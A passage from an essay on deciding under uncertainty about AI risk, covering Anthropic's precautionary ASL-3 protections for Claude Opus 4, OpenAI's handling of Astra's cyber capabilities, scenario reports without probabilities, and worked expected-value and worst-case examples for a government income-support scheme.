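*Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that Anthropic had found an earlier model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, far enough below the ASL-3 threshold to need only the basic protections. Anthropic had not determined whether Claude Opus 4 needed ASL-3 protections but could not rule it out, so it applied them as a precaution. It had determined that Opus 4 did not need the stricter ASL-4 protections. Anthropic was therefore agnostic about whether Opus 4 needed ASL-3 and disbelieved that it needed ASL-4.

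One test result shows why it was hard to decide. According to *Claude 4*, a set of notes on the model, people planning how to acquire a bioweapon scored 63% with help from Opus 4, compared with 25% for a control group. That is 2.53 times as high, under Anthropic's limit of 2.8 for this test. But both scores had a margin of 13 percentage points. If each could be off by that much in either direction, the true ratio could be anywhere from 1.3 to 6.3, so the result did not prove that the model was below the limit.

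Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* examines whether Anthropic's tests supported its decision. Anthropic's rule required only that the tests leave open whether Opus 4 was dangerous, not that they show it was, and a weak test can meet that requirement as well as a strong one.

Requiring safeguards unless danger has been ruled out makes bad testing expensive for a company and gives it a reason to find out more. If safeguards applied only to models shown to be dangerous, a company could avoid them by testing badly. However, some harmless models will also carry safeguards that inconvenience their users, and Anthropic expected its filters to block a few legitimate requests. The company also warned that determining a model's status takes longer as the model approaches a threshold, so such cases are likely to become more common.

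A company that suspends judgement about a risk can still act differently later from one that believes the risk is real. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic told TIME that the company was not certain Opus 4 posed a severe risk (*New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*). Anthropic continued its evaluation and said it might remove the new protections if the model turned out not to need them. A company that believed its model was over the threshold would have no reason to say this.

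OpenAI faced a similar question about Astra in August 2026. Under its rules, a model reaches a Critical level of cybersecurity capability if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, said the company could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and expanded its testing. It also planned to slow development until the right safeguards were in place, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

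On 1 September, OpenAI announced that it now believed Astra was at the Critical level. By then, experts had tested the model against a well-protected browser and operating system. Astra found previously unknown flaws in both and combined them to break out of the browser's protections and gain full control of the operating system from an ordinary user account.

The change from suspended judgement to belief did not bring a new halt. OpenAI had already strengthened its protections by then and judged them good enough for release. It released Astra two days later, as OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) records, while limiting access to the most advanced cybersecurity functions. (Some of the earlier delay had another cause, since OpenAI had also paused certain training after the incident with the agents, in which Astra was not involved.)

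It would be a mistake to count the August statement as a successful forecast. OpenAI said on 7 August that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, and that would still have been true if the later tests had shown that Astra fell short. The company said what it would do, but very little about how likely it thought the capability was.

### Scenarios without probabilities

Governments often receive several scenarios instead of a forecast. The International AI Safety Report 2026, written by an international group of experts, describes paths to 2030 that range from a plateau in AI capabilities to rapid acceleration. It presents them as plausible but does not assign them probabilities.

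A reader can infer that the experts don't rule out any of these paths. She can also test a plan against each of them. If the plan does better than the alternatives whether progress stops, continues or speeds up, she doesn't need to know which is most likely. She can also work out which early signs to expect on each path, so that she notices sooner which one we are on.

A reader cannot infer from a list of three plausible scenarios that they are equally likely, or that the middle one is the experts' best guess. An expert who gives rapid acceleration a 5% chance and one who gives it 80% could both endorse the list, provided they agree on what is plausible. The number of scenarios isn't evidence of their likelihood either, because the writers could have split "progress continues" into two versions without learning anything about AI.

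Scenarios are therefore of little help in judging a plan that is worthwhile in only one of them. Preparing for rapid acceleration might be worth the money if acceleration has an 80% chance of happening and a waste if it has a 5% chance. To decide, the reader has to supply a probability or use a decision rule that doesn't need one.

### One precaution under three forecasts

Suppose a government is considering an income-support scheme in case AI becomes able to do every fully remote job by the end of 2030. If that happens and the scheme isn't ready, the country will lose $100 billion. Having the scheme ready would prevent the whole loss, but the government has to pay $20 billion for it whether or not it turns out to be needed.

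The expected loss from doing nothing is the probability of the event times $100 billion. The scheme is therefore worth building if the probability is above 20%.

| Forecast | Expected loss without the scheme | Cost of the scheme | Choice by expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $5 billion | $20 billion | Do nothing |
| 50% | $50 billion | $20 billion | Build |
| 5% to 70% | $5 billion to $70 billion | $20 billion | No answer |

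A minister who disbelieves should do nothing, and one who says 50% should build. Ines's range includes probabilities above and below 20%, so she can't decide by expected value. A common alternative is to choose the option with the lowest maximum expected loss. Elga eventually conceded that his argument about the two bets did not refute it. Under this rule, Ines should build, because doing nothing could have an expected loss of $70 billion.

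Her decision also depends on the price:

| Cost of the scheme | 5% | 50% | 5% to 70%, by expected value | 5% to 70%, by highest expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3 billion | Build | Build | Build | Build |
| $20 billion | Do nothing | Build | No answer | Build |
| $60 billion | Do nothing | Do nothing | No answer | Build |
| $80 billion | Do nothing | Do nothing | Do nothing | Do nothing |

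If the precaution costs $3 billion or $80 billion, Ines gets a definite answer even though she has no view on whether the event will happen. If it costs $60 billion, she pays for it under the worst-case rule, while someone who put the probability at 50% would refuse. She is then acting as though the probability were 70%, treating an event she can't exclude as likely. The rule may still be justified if a government should avoid large losses, but Ines shouldn't mistake it for a forecast.

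Other rules use no probabilities. One is to minimise the worst possible loss. Without the scheme, that loss is $100 billion, so a government following this rule would build the scheme at any lower cost, even if it were almost sure that the scheme would never be needed. Another is to minimise the largest possible regret, where regret is the difference between what you lost and the least you could have lost. Without the scheme, the largest regret is $100 billion minus the scheme's cost, which occurs if the event happens. With the scheme, it is the cost, which occurs if the event doesn't happen. The largest regret is therefore smaller with the scheme whenever it costs less than $50 billion, which is also when a forecast of 50% would justify building it. Someone who rejects Alexander's 50% rule as a way to form beliefs may therefore still act as if she accepted it.

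Worst-case rules don't always favour precautions. Suppose the scheme might also cost the economy $100 billion, and Ines can say only that the chance of this is between 0 and 60%. The highest expected loss with the scheme is now $80 billion ($20 billion plus $60 billion), which is more than the $70 billion without it, so under the same rule she should do nothing. Cowen's point about the dangers of refusing AI and Narayanan and Kapoor's about the dangers of restricting it matter because anyone who applies a worst-case rule to AI has to apply it to the precaution too.

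The example also assumes that the scheme prevents the entire loss. If it prevented only a quarter, it would save $12.5 billion on a forecast of 50% and $17.5 billion on a forecast of 70%, and would not be worth $20 billion on either. Another reader of AI Snake Oil points out that policymakers need to know how much a policy would change the risk, and that people who estimate the risk of AI catastrophe rarely state which precautions they assume. A forecaster might say 5% because she expects governments to act, and her forecast would be wrong if they took it as a reason to do nothing.

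Ines could also find out more before she decides. Suppose a study could reveal for certain, and in time, whether AI will reach the milestone. The government would then build the scheme only if it was needed. At a probability of 5%, this reduces the expected loss from $5 billion to $1 billion, a saving of $4 billion. At 50%, it reduces the loss from $20 billion to $10 billion. The saving is never less than $4 billion across Ines's range, and it reaches $16 billion at 20%, where building and not building have the same expected loss. Ines can therefore recommend paying up to $4 billion for the study, even though she can't say whether the government should build the scheme for $20 billion. A real study would be less conclusive and therefore worth less, and one that reported in 2031 would come too late to be worth anything.
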